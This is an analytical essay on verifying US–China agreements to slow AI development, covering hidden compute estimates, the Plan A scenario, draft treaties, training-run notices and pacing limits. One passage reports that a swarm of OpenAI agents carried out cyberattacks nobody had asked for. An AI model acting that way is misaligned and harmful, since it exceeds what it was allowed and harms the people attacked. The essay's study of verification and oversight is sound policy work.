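Estimates of China's total AI compute vary quite a lot. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst worked back from China's use of AI to get 2.8 million H100-equivalents, while a colleague who separately added up chip supplies got 2.7 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first estimate depends on a guess that 20 per cent of China's chips were running at any time. The analyst calculated that China needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and divided by that share. Using 10 per cent would give 5.6 million, and using 30 per cent would give 1.9 million.

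### What stays out of sight

A rival that could count every chip would still learn little about how well a laboratory uses them. According to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, but its models are only about seven months ahead. The Institute for Progress puts the advantage in training compute at 16 to 1 and the lead at 6.5 months. It attributes China's ability to keep up partly to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China denies American accusations that its developers do this maliciously. Better algorithms may also help, but laboratories can keep those secret.

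A limit on a rival's compute is a fairly loose limit on what its models can do, compared with a limit on missiles, which can each carry only so many warheads.

Unreleased models are even harder to observe. A laboratory can use a new model internally for months, and its cooling fans and published products may not show this. Outsiders also know little about how well a laboratory protects its models from theft, which could eliminate a lead overnight. Their information often comes from people. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* analyses a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, discussed its computing resources and how it trained its models.

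Intelligence agencies presumably know more than the public does, but outsiders doubt they know enough. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* urges American agencies to develop their own means of monitoring AI compute. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses American chips and cloud services without a scheme for identifying customers.

### How far ahead is the United States?

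After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, President Trump said publicly that the United States was leading China in AI "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A worst-case planner in Washington would probably stress how close China might be instead.

Most other estimates of the American lead are shorter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. Using a broader index of capabilities, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that Western experts generally put the lead at around six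 months. The policy analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that it was "several months or more".

Trump's figure is possible. The gap has reached 14 months before, and it may be wider for some abilities than for others. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, performed well below the newest leading models on hacking tasks. Trump may have been counting unreleased American models, although China may have some too. He also had a political reason to stress the lead, since he was explaining why he would not slow down.

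If a planner assumed that the smallest gap on record could recur, the worst case would be a gap of four months, or less if a Chinese laboratory had an unreleased model. American policymakers might respond to either that figure or a gap of a year, but the president's own estimate is closer to a year.

### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines what follows if the usual argument for racing is correct. Supporters of a race expect artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to give the first state that develops it a decisive military advantage, which might, for example, let it stop a rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Supporters also assume that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

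Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Even if the state kept control, the system could give a few people enough power to escape democratic checks. Both states should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and each should race only if it believes the other will. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as Jervis's Stag Hunt, and conclude that verification could resolve it.

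Some invented numbers show how much trust this would take. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, racing alone 3, a race between both 2, and holding back while the other races 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p),

which means that p must be greater than two-thirds. The table changes one or two of the values at a time.

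| Assumption | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| Values as above | 67% |
| A race between both is worth 1, because it is more dangerous | 50% |
| Falling behind is worth −10, because the winner would dominate | 92% |
| Falling behind is worth −10 and a race between both −5 | 83% |
| Racing alone is worth 5, because the winner expects to be safe | No level is enough |

In most of these cases a state needs good evidence of restraint but not certainty, so partial verification could be enough. But the assumption of a decisive advantage strengthens the case for restraint, because a race would be more dangerous, and also calls for better verification, because misplaced trust would do more harm.

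The last row is the hardest case for their argument. A government that thinks it can win alone at an acceptable risk faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round it will not hold back, whatever it learns about its rival. Trump seemed to reason this way in September when he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Katzke and Futerman also expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Inspectors learn least about other things when both are true. Colossus 2 is evidence against their expectation, because its buildings serve several companies that sell AI products.

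### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

There is little public evidence of what Chinese leaders believe about American AI programmes, and most of it consists of statements meant for foreigners. At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other" (Xinhua, *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, 2026). Describing Xi's private view in May, Trump said that Xi acknowledged how well the United States was doing and saw the two countries as "fighting for it" (Guldogan, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi*, 2026). This account is second-hand, and Trump has an interest in flattering the American programme. If it's accurate, Xi takes American strength seriously, but it doesn't show that he fears something hidden.

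Chinese AI developers can already see an American advantage. In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips, and had never been money. In January 2026 other Chinese AI leaders played down hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

Chinese planners could imagine a hostile American project from public statements alone. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. The same year Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". It is unknown whether China's leaders take such statements into account in their planning. Historians have the record of a Politburo meeting at which Soviet generals and politicians argued over inspections,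 but no comparable record of Chinese leaders discussing AI has become public.

### Racing for money

Commercial gain may explain much of the race, even if neither country fears what the other might be hiding. In August 2026 Michael Selig, head of the US commodity futures regulator, said that some people called compute "digital oil" and that America needed to dominate these markets. Gulf News' *'Digital oil'* quotes Trump at the same event talking about jobs, taxes and medical advances. American companies also have strong rivals at home. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so each of those two is probably a bigger commercial threat to the other than any Chinese firm is.

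China's programmes also have commercial aims. Chan describes its national plans as efforts to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government, although its army and security agencies want AI too. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that had called for a new Manhattan Project, argues that China's freely available models strengthen its industry. Factories that use AI generate data, which developers can use to improve the models.

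The scale of American construction supports the commercial explanation. If American companies were building as a precaution against a hidden Chinese programme, one would expect them to have slowed as evidence of China's chip shortage accumulated. Instead, Epoch AI expects the Colossus 2 data centre to grow from 1.1 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million by early 2027, and SpaceX already shares the site with Anthropic, a competitor.

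Profit explains American export controls less well, because the controls reduce Nvidia's sales. They are partly a response to what China might do with more chips. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States protects its advantage in compute, and in the other, it fails to act and Chinese firms catch up. Anthropic is worried about what China could build in the future, as McNamara was about the Soviet Union in 1961. It would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, so its warning may reflect both motives.

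Fear of China also affects decisions about whether to slow down. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development, and the heads of other leading companies agreed. Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026)). A planner who was arming only because of what he could not see of a rival's programme would relax on learning that the rival was a year behind. Trump already believed that China was at least that far behind, and he treated the lead as a reason to keep going.

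## How large an AI project could stay hidden, and would it matter?

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each would have to ask how much compute the other had kept out of the agreement. The most detailed public attempt at an answer is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. *AI 2040* calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the two governments reach a deal around the end of the decade, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The forecasters call this a "verified slowdown", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). They give something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance, according to a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo by 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

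Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, summarises its verification scheme in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can inspect. Companies continue to develop AI there, under a limit on capabilities that both countries raise together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts.

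### How much compute could China hide?

The paper assumes that neither government trusts the other, so it considers what a determined cheat could achieve. It estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China begins a year before the deal and carries out the diversion well, and that the United States carries out its part of the plan competently. American agencies might still have strong suspicions, as they did for years about the Soviet biological programme.

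In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. In one branch, a covert project in China has about 500,000, so AI research elsewhere has about 200 times as much compute. That project is fairly small compared with the authors' median estimate of what China could divert, which was about 1.5 million before allowing for the chance that the United States later finds the project. At the top of their interval, 2.8 million, the ratio would fall to about 36 to 1.

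If the true figure is as likely to be above the interval as below it, a competent Chinese effort has about one chance in ten of exceeding 2.8 million. An American planner who wanted to be 95 per cent safe would have to prepare for more than 2.8 million if China were certain to cheat, but for only about 2.8 million if the chance of cheating were even.

The scenario's covert project would use 500,000 H100-equivalents, four times as many as Epoch AI has found in any single Chinese data centre. But smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, so the country may already have enough smuggled chips for such a project. Most of these are presumably in ordinary commercial use, and a deal would reveal many of them. Even so, 500,000 does not seem an unreasonably high guess.

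Alexander writes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were in monitored data centres. The estimate doesn't support this, because it is a share of the world's compute, not China's. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, puts China's share of the world's compute at 8 per cent before the deal and America's at 80. If the hidden chips came out of China's 8 per cent, a project with 1.4 per cent of the world's compute would use about a sixth of China's chips. Chinese planners would have a similar worry on a larger scale, since an American project using the same fraction of its country's chips would be ten times as big.

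### Why the authors expect a hidden project to be slow

Researchers test ideas by training models, so the authors treat compute as a main driver of AI progress. According to Davidson, they estimate that ten times as much compute would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. By the same rule, a project with less compute would be slower. If legal projects with compute C could finish the work in time T, a hidden project with compute H would need

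T × (C / H)^0.7,

because 10 to the power of 0.7 is about 5. The table applies this to work that the world's legal AI research, with 100 million H100-equivalents, could finish in one year. The last column uses an invented rule in which ten times as much compute only doubles the speed.

| Hidden compute (H100-equivalents) | Share of world total | Years needed if 10 times the compute is 5 times as fast | Years needed if it is only twice as fast |
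|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 77 | 6.5 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 41 | 5 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 19 | 3.5 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 12 | 3 |

These figures are rough, since the authors use a more detailed model. They also make the legal side look stronger than it would be, because rival companies would not pool their compute. In a discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the scenario's team estimates that the covert project would have about a thirtieth of the leading laboratories' compute before the deal. By the authors' rule, it would need about 11 years to do what those laboratories could have done in one. Alexander similarly reports that a cheat with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

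A slow project has to stay secret for longer. If monitors had a 10 per cent chance of discovering it each year, they would have a 65 per cent chance within ten years but only 19 per cent within two. Its chips would also wear out. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, only about a third would still work after a decade, and monitors would be watching the supply of new ones.

The team's best guess is that a covert project has about a 10 per cent chance of building AI that matches top human experts before 2040 without being detected. They think the deal is about 50 per cent likely to dissolve or badly weaken by then. If they are roughly right, the two governments should worry more about the deal breaking down than about a hidden project.

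The harm a hidden project could do also depends on what everyone else is doing. In the scenario, legal compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the late 2030s the rest of the world would already have vast numbers of expert-level AI systems, so a covert project would need considerably better ones to threaten anyone. Under a complete halt, a covert project could gain an advantage by going only slightly past where everyone else had stopped.

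### If compute matters less than the authors think

The last column of the table assumes that extra compute brings only modest gains in speed, in which case a hidden project might need three to five years instead of several decades. Nobody outside the leading companies can say which column is closer to the truth. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the public evidence does not establish how far compute limits frontier research, and that studies of automated AI research have reached different conclusions about it.

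Kokotajlo argues that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the main AI companies, with all their compute, could probably get there within a few months. Anyone who fears a fast hidden project should therefore fear the present race even more. The arithmetic supports this even under the weaker rule, since legal research would then need only about five months to match two years of the hidden project's work.

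This is a good argument that a deal with imperfect verification is better than no deal. It is a weaker argument that the deal would be safe, because a government that signed would still face a rival able to win in two years. The argument also depends on the hidden and legal projects using similar methods. A covert team that found a far better algorithm could keep it secret and use it to make up for a large shortage of chips.

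### Better algorithms

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how well verification would work if dangerous AI came to need less compute. They think inspectors could still monitor declared data centres, where they could cut the power as a last resort, and track new chips, because the supply chain is concentrated. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. Small sites also look more like ordinary buildings and have fewer employees who might talk.

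Suppose dangerous AI needs 15 million H100-equivalents when the deal begins, 30 times what the scenario's covert project has. The table shows how long the deal could last before better algorithms made a smaller amount enough.

| Time for the compute needed to halve | Years until 500,000 is enough | Years until 10,000 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 11 |
| 2 years | 10 | 21 |
| 5 years | 25 | 53 |

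At the fastest of these rates, a project the size of the one in the scenario would become dangerous halfway through Plan A, and by the end satellites might no longer be able to find a dangerous project. Alexander accepts that once university-grade hardware is enough for a dangerous project, a deal between governments that don't trust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few machines. This is one reason the plan aims to solve the main safety problems within about a decade, though the pause would continue if that took longer.

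It is hard to predict how quickly algorithms would improve under a deal. Scher cites an analysis of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those techniques with less than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important techniques bring most of their benefit only at scale. A hidden team could therefore invent techniques on a few chips and still need thousands to learn which ones were useful.

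Governments could also restrict the research itself. Scher thinks tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills, few enough to monitor, and guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls this guess speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, an improvement that used to take one year would take at least ten. Progress would probably slow by less, because researchers would drop their least promising ideas first.

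He lists 28 ways to enforce such a ban, including interviews with researchers, short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. The American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which he suggests as a model, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Short-notice inspections have a weaker record. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand one at any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

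A completely new kind of AI could much more quickly reduce the compute a hidden project needs. By one common but very uncertain estimate, the human brain performs about a million billion operations a second, roughly as many as a single H100. Someone who knew how to build a system as efficient as the brain could therefore run hundreds of thousands of copies on 500,000 H100-equivalents. A member of the Plan A team answers that such leaps have been rare at low levels of compute, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. That record is reassuring, but it reflects the work of human researchers, and AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so breakthroughs may become more frequent.

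### Ideas that leak from legal projects

A covert project could use other people's discoveries instead of making its own. Plan A makes this easier because it requires companies to publish how they train their models, and a covert team could read what they publish. Kokotajlo wants this openness because it would speed up safety research and let rival companies and governments spot dangerous work quickly.

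Plan A tries to limit the damage by having legal AI improve mainly through more compute, which a hidden project can't match, while regulators hold back new algorithms. It also predicts that companies will spend less on inventing algorithms they would have to give away. Both should help. But regulators would have to recognise a dangerous technique among thousands of harmless ones, and under the plan a company can publish a new method before anyone decides whether others may use it. Davidson points out that a cheat could then adopt every banned technique almost at once.

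If 500,000 H100-equivalents give a project a thirtieth of the compute it needs, published techniques that made training 30 times more efficient would close the gap. By the paper's rule, even a threefold gain would reduce the 11 years to about five.

### Starting from stronger models

The date of the deal matters because a covert project would start with the best models its government had at the time. If AI systems could already do most AI research by then, the project could also use them as a large, tireless research staff. Scher notes that such systems are much harder to detect than human researchers, although governments could monitor them intensively with fewer legal objections.

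Kokotajlo's team is fairly comfortable with a deal that begins about a year before AI can fully automate programming, but would prefer an earlier start and is much more worried about a later one. Suppose, for illustration, that a later start gave a covert team a stronger model to begin with, which let it work three times as fast. An 11-year project would then take less than four years, and monitors with a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year would probably miss it.

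A hidden project could also try to use the expert-level models sold by companies operating legally. The team thinks this would be very hard to hide, because monitors would check what people used those models for. This monitoring doesn't cover copies a government made before the deal.

Governments would also need time to put an agreement into effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would introduce its rules in stages. This is more practical than introducing them all at once, but it gives a dishonest government more time to hide chips. The Plan A estimate assumes China has one year to prepare. If negotiations were public and took three years, China could hide more chips than estimated.

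### What inspectors could check, and how soon

Three technical reports from 2025 indicate roughly how much verification is possible. They agree more about known data centres than hidden ones.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could begin physically inspecting AI chips immediately if they allowed each other into their data centres. They also discuss having chips confirm their own location remotely, which would require less access but more advanced technology.

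Baker and colleagues were optimistic that states could eventually verify how a country uses large amounts of compute. They identified six largely independent ways to check this: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A country trying to cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. But engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

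*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), a University of Oxford report, considers several possible agreements and argues that governments' ability to reach one may depend on whether they can verify it. For known data centres, it describes mostly the same tools as the other two reports, including inspectors, cameras, and monitoring devices on and around the chips.

All three reports rely on satellites, whistleblowers and human intelligence to find hidden data centres. Harack and colleagues also suggest monitoring electricity use. Scher and Thiergart suggest this too, along with tracking where AI researchers work. Baker and colleagues include intercepted communications. Koopmanschap and Barten compared these reports with five other proposals and found that none examined whether its methods would still work if dangerous AI needed less compute. The eight proposals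 also paid more attention to monitored chips than to finding hidden ones.

Known data centres could probably be closely monitored fairly soon. Alexander thinks the equipment would take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the first batch would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would then add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. The team also thinks that large data centres hold about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress, so monitoring could cover most of that compute after a few years' work.

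Nobody can give a similar date for finding the rest. Using Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that public sources could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a named company. The other 4.5 million, or 22 per cent, included about 1.1 million in China. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary use by smaller companies, and governments with access to sales records could trace many of them. But investigators would have to account for nearly all of them before they could say that no more than 1.4 per cent of the world total was missing.

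Once inspectors control the supply of new chips, they only have to search for those that already existed when the deal began. Tracking production early is valuable because inspectors won't have to search later for any chip that went straight from the factory to a monitored data centre.

### Cheating with declared compute

Davidson thinks a government that wanted to break the deal might do better to use its declared data centres, whose growing capacity he calls "dry tinder". By 2033 they would have about 100 times as much compute as when the deal began, so by the authors' rule an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster. Work that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take two weeks, and by 2040 it might take less than a day. Monitors would have years to find a covert project with 1 per cent of the world's compute, but a sudden violation at declared sites might be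 over before they agreed on what was happening.

Kokotajlo proposes publishing research activity as it happens, so that companies and governments around the world can raise the alarm. He considers this safer than relying on auditors who visit once a month and might miss the significance of what they are shown. If a warning failed to stop a violation, each side could destroy the other's new data centres. The two countries would build these centres abroad, within each other's reach, and fit the chips with switches that the rival controls, so that neither side would have to attack the other's home territory.

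Davidson doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own in return. The same fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear first strike would here discourage the honest side from enforcing the deal. The cheat might also have copied its models elsewhere in the meantime. A delay of a few days while leaders decided could be enough for the violation to succeed.

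Davidson leans towards limiting the growth of compute and letting algorithms improve slowly instead. That would leave less computing power for a sudden violation at known sites, but it would also help hidden projects, because new algorithms are easier to steal than new data centres. He suggests improving security and favouring methods that work only with very large amounts of compute. He is not sure which approach is safer, and suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't either.

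## Which AI agreements could work with partial verification?

The more a state gives up by complying with an agreement, the more it usually loses if its rival secretly cheats. Plan A would limit what AI systems can do, so a hidden project could overtake everyone who complied. Governments could also choose a weaker agreement, such as telling each other in advance about large training runs, or a stricter one, such as halting work on superintelligence altogether.

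Suppose an agreement is worth B to a state if its rival complies, and a violation that monitors miss costs the state H, both compared with having no agreement. If monitors catch a violation in time, the agreement ends and the state is back where it started. If the rival cheats with probability p and monitors detect this in time with probability d, the state gains from signing when

(1 − p) × B > p × (1 − d) × H.

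The largest tolerable chance of a miss is therefore the odds that the rival complies, divided by H/B. The table uses invented values of H/B.

| Agreement | Harm of a missed violation relative to the benefit (H/B) | Detection needed if the rival has a 10% chance of cheating | Detection needed if it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | 0.5 | None | None |
| Limit on the pace of development | 5 | None | 80% |
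| Halt, if the state expects to win a race safely | 100 | 91% | 99% |
| Halt, if the state expects a race to end in disaster | 2 | None | 50% |

Monitoring would still be useful where the table lists "None", because a rival that knows nobody is looking is more likely to cheat. The last two rows differ only in what the state expects from a race. If it thinks a race would probably be catastrophic, a secret violation mostly brings back a danger it already faced, whereas a state that expects to win safely could lose everything. Two officials who agree on how well monitoring would work may therefore disagree about signing because they expect different outcomes from a race.

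### Advance notice of large training runs

Daley works through an agreement of the least demanding kind. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set amount of computation before starting it, and could carry it out only under monitoring, but neither would have to slow down. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A jointly run technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and other evidence, and could ask for access to a site if it found a discrepancy. Other countries that host chips would have to cooperate too. The agreement would also need rules for adding up runs that a developer split among several firms to keep each part below the threshold.

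Monitors would need to detect large training runs while they were under way. Daley points out that finding a run after the developer had trained and copied the model would provide information but no warning. Suppose the threshold is 10^27 operations, and a hidden project has 500,000 H100-equivalents running at half their peak speed. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so the project would reach the threshold in about 46 days. Monitors with a 10 per cent chance of noticing the run each week would be slightly more likely to miss it than to catch it, but they would have an 85 per cent chance of catching at least one of three such runs.

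Partial verification might be good enough for an agreement to give notice of training runs. A state that missed a rival's run would lose some months of preparation, but it would have continued its own research and given up no capability. Regular notices would also help planners judge how far ahead the rival could be, as long as declared sites accounted for most of the rival's chips.

### How demands for access can grow

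Daley's main worry is that attempts to solve one verification problem will make another worse. A rival could learn how often a laboratory runs experiments even from summary reports, and how reliable a country's computing base is from chip failures. It could combine this information with satellite images, electricity use and hiring records, and reanalyse stored data years later with better AI. A state that fears this restricts what it reports. The other side is then less sure about compliance and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying.

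An inspected state has to plan for the worst case and assume that its rival will learn as much as it possibly could. Domestic opponents add to the problem by treating any remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Officials then ask for stricter monitoring to satisfy these opponents, and the other side becomes more worried about its secrets.

Daley suggests extending Vaynman's demonstrable control to the whole agreement, so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants experts to test claims about evasion under conditions agreed beforehand, so that opponents can't raise the same doubts whenever a deal comes close. Seismologists did similar joint work for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but AI would need much shorter rounds. Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle rather than stop it,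 and says the idea that such filtering would work against a hostile state is conjecture.

A missed run does limited harm under a notice agreement, so the monitoring state can stop asking for access fairly early. It would have much more reason to keep asking under a halt. Daley doesn't stress this advantage of notice agreements.

### Why a leader might refuse

A warning helps both states only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. Daley accepts that a state expecting a lasting monopoly would have no incentive to join an agreement, since a warning would give its rival time to respond.

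Suppose a warning would cut the leader's chance of winning from 70 to 60 per cent, but would also bring it a benefit worth 0.5 by sparing it surprises and emergency programmes of its own. If winning brings a temporary lead worth 2, the leader's expected loss from the warning is 0.2, which is less than the benefit, so it should sign. If winning brings a lasting monopoly worth 20, the expected loss rises to 2 and the leader should refuse.

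This is a serious obstacle, because President Trump talks about AI as a race that somebody will win. But the American lead is probably short, and the United States could easily lose it. Washington might also learn more than Beijing from an exchange of notices, since it has the poorer view of its rival's data centres. These points could persuade an American government that was unsure of staying ahead, but probably not one that was confident of winning for good.

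### A shared limit on pace

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,224 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the means to slow down together but did not yet call for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request.

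Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that it was time to slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that democratic governments then seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He called the evaluators the key to making any commitment verifiable. He offered no comparable method for coordination with authoritarian states, but said that governments should take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

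In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined American legislation in November, including a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first.

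To enforce a waiting period, monitors would have to know which models a company was using internally, and satellites cannot show that. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that develops monitoring equipment, lists claims that such equipment might one day confirm. One is that a group of chips is only running models, not training them. Confirming this would not be enough, because it would also be true of chips running AI agents that do research. A more useful claim is that the chips are running a particular model that has passed agreed tests. Amodo is trying out a system on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies are a long way from monitoring a whole data centre, let alone one in a rival country.

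Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories have withheld full employee-like access from their evaluators to protect their intellectual property. This is a mild form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, since the laboratories chose these evaluators themselves. The laboratories would be far more reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors.

How quickly monitors must find a violation depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. Suppose both countries agree to halve the pace of progress, and one secretly carries on as before. The table shows how far ahead the violator gets, in months of progress at the original pace.

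| Time until discovery | Gain if the cheat's speed stays constant | Gain if its speed doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 3 | 6 |
| 9 months | 4.5 | 16.5 |

If the United States began seven months ahead, it could discover Chinese cheating after six months and still be in the lead. If discovery took nine months, it might be far behind. A limit on the pace of AI development can therefore work even if a violation lasts a few months, but only if monitors find the violation before the cheater's progress speeds up too much.

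Washington might not need an agreement to slow down a little. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if it could not learn from American models and methods. If American laboratories held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from during that time, so the gap might hardly change. American agencies would still want to watch Chinese progress to see whether the lead was shrinking, but they would not have to prove that China had broken a rule. The argument is weaker if Chinese developers can make progress on their own or steal unreleased American models.

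In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. They would define when automated AI research becomes severely risky, and past that point encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and wider use of existing AI. Despite their uncertainty about slowing down, they recommend developing verification technology now, because governments that distrust each other could not reach an agreement without it.

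Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop China catching up. Amodei gives some grounds for that concern, because he wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking its cooperation. Inspectors could show Beijing that American companies had slowed down, but they could not show that the export controls served any purpose except keeping China behind.

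### A halt to work on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but not for smaller ones, and could keep using existing AI. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with about four times as much computation as the ban would allow.

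The United States and China would lead the coalition, find existing chips, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. A cluster of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify.

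The table shows how long hidden clusters of various sizes would need, again running at half their peak speed. The last column is for a dangerous run of 10^27 operations, a figure invented for illustration.

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the ban's limit of 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
| 500,000 | about 1 hour | 46 days |

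A halt could survive many small monitoring errors, such as missed clusters of 16 chips, but hardly any large ones. A site with 10,000 chips, about the largest that satellites might overlook, could exceed the limit in a few days. This would not be a disaster by itself, because developers had already trained models of that size before anyone proposed the treaty. The gap between the legal limit and a dangerous run gives monitors time to catch violations, much as IAEA inspectors try to detect missing plutonium before anyone can turn it into a bomb. But better algorithms would narrow the gap, and a project with 500,000 chips could cross it in weeks.

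It would also have to cover more countries than the other agreements. The paper proposing the draft treaty estimates that an American pause would give the United States about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. The paper considers its scheme technically sufficient as of November 2025, but concedes that there was no political will for it. It also accepts that the scheme would end the United States' lead, give up useful capabilities, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian rule.

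Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, Common Dreams reports. American regulators could enforce such a law at home, but it would give them no information about what China was doing.

### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, oppose all such agreements. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not comply. They believe China wants AI arms control because it is behind and hopes to slow everyone else.

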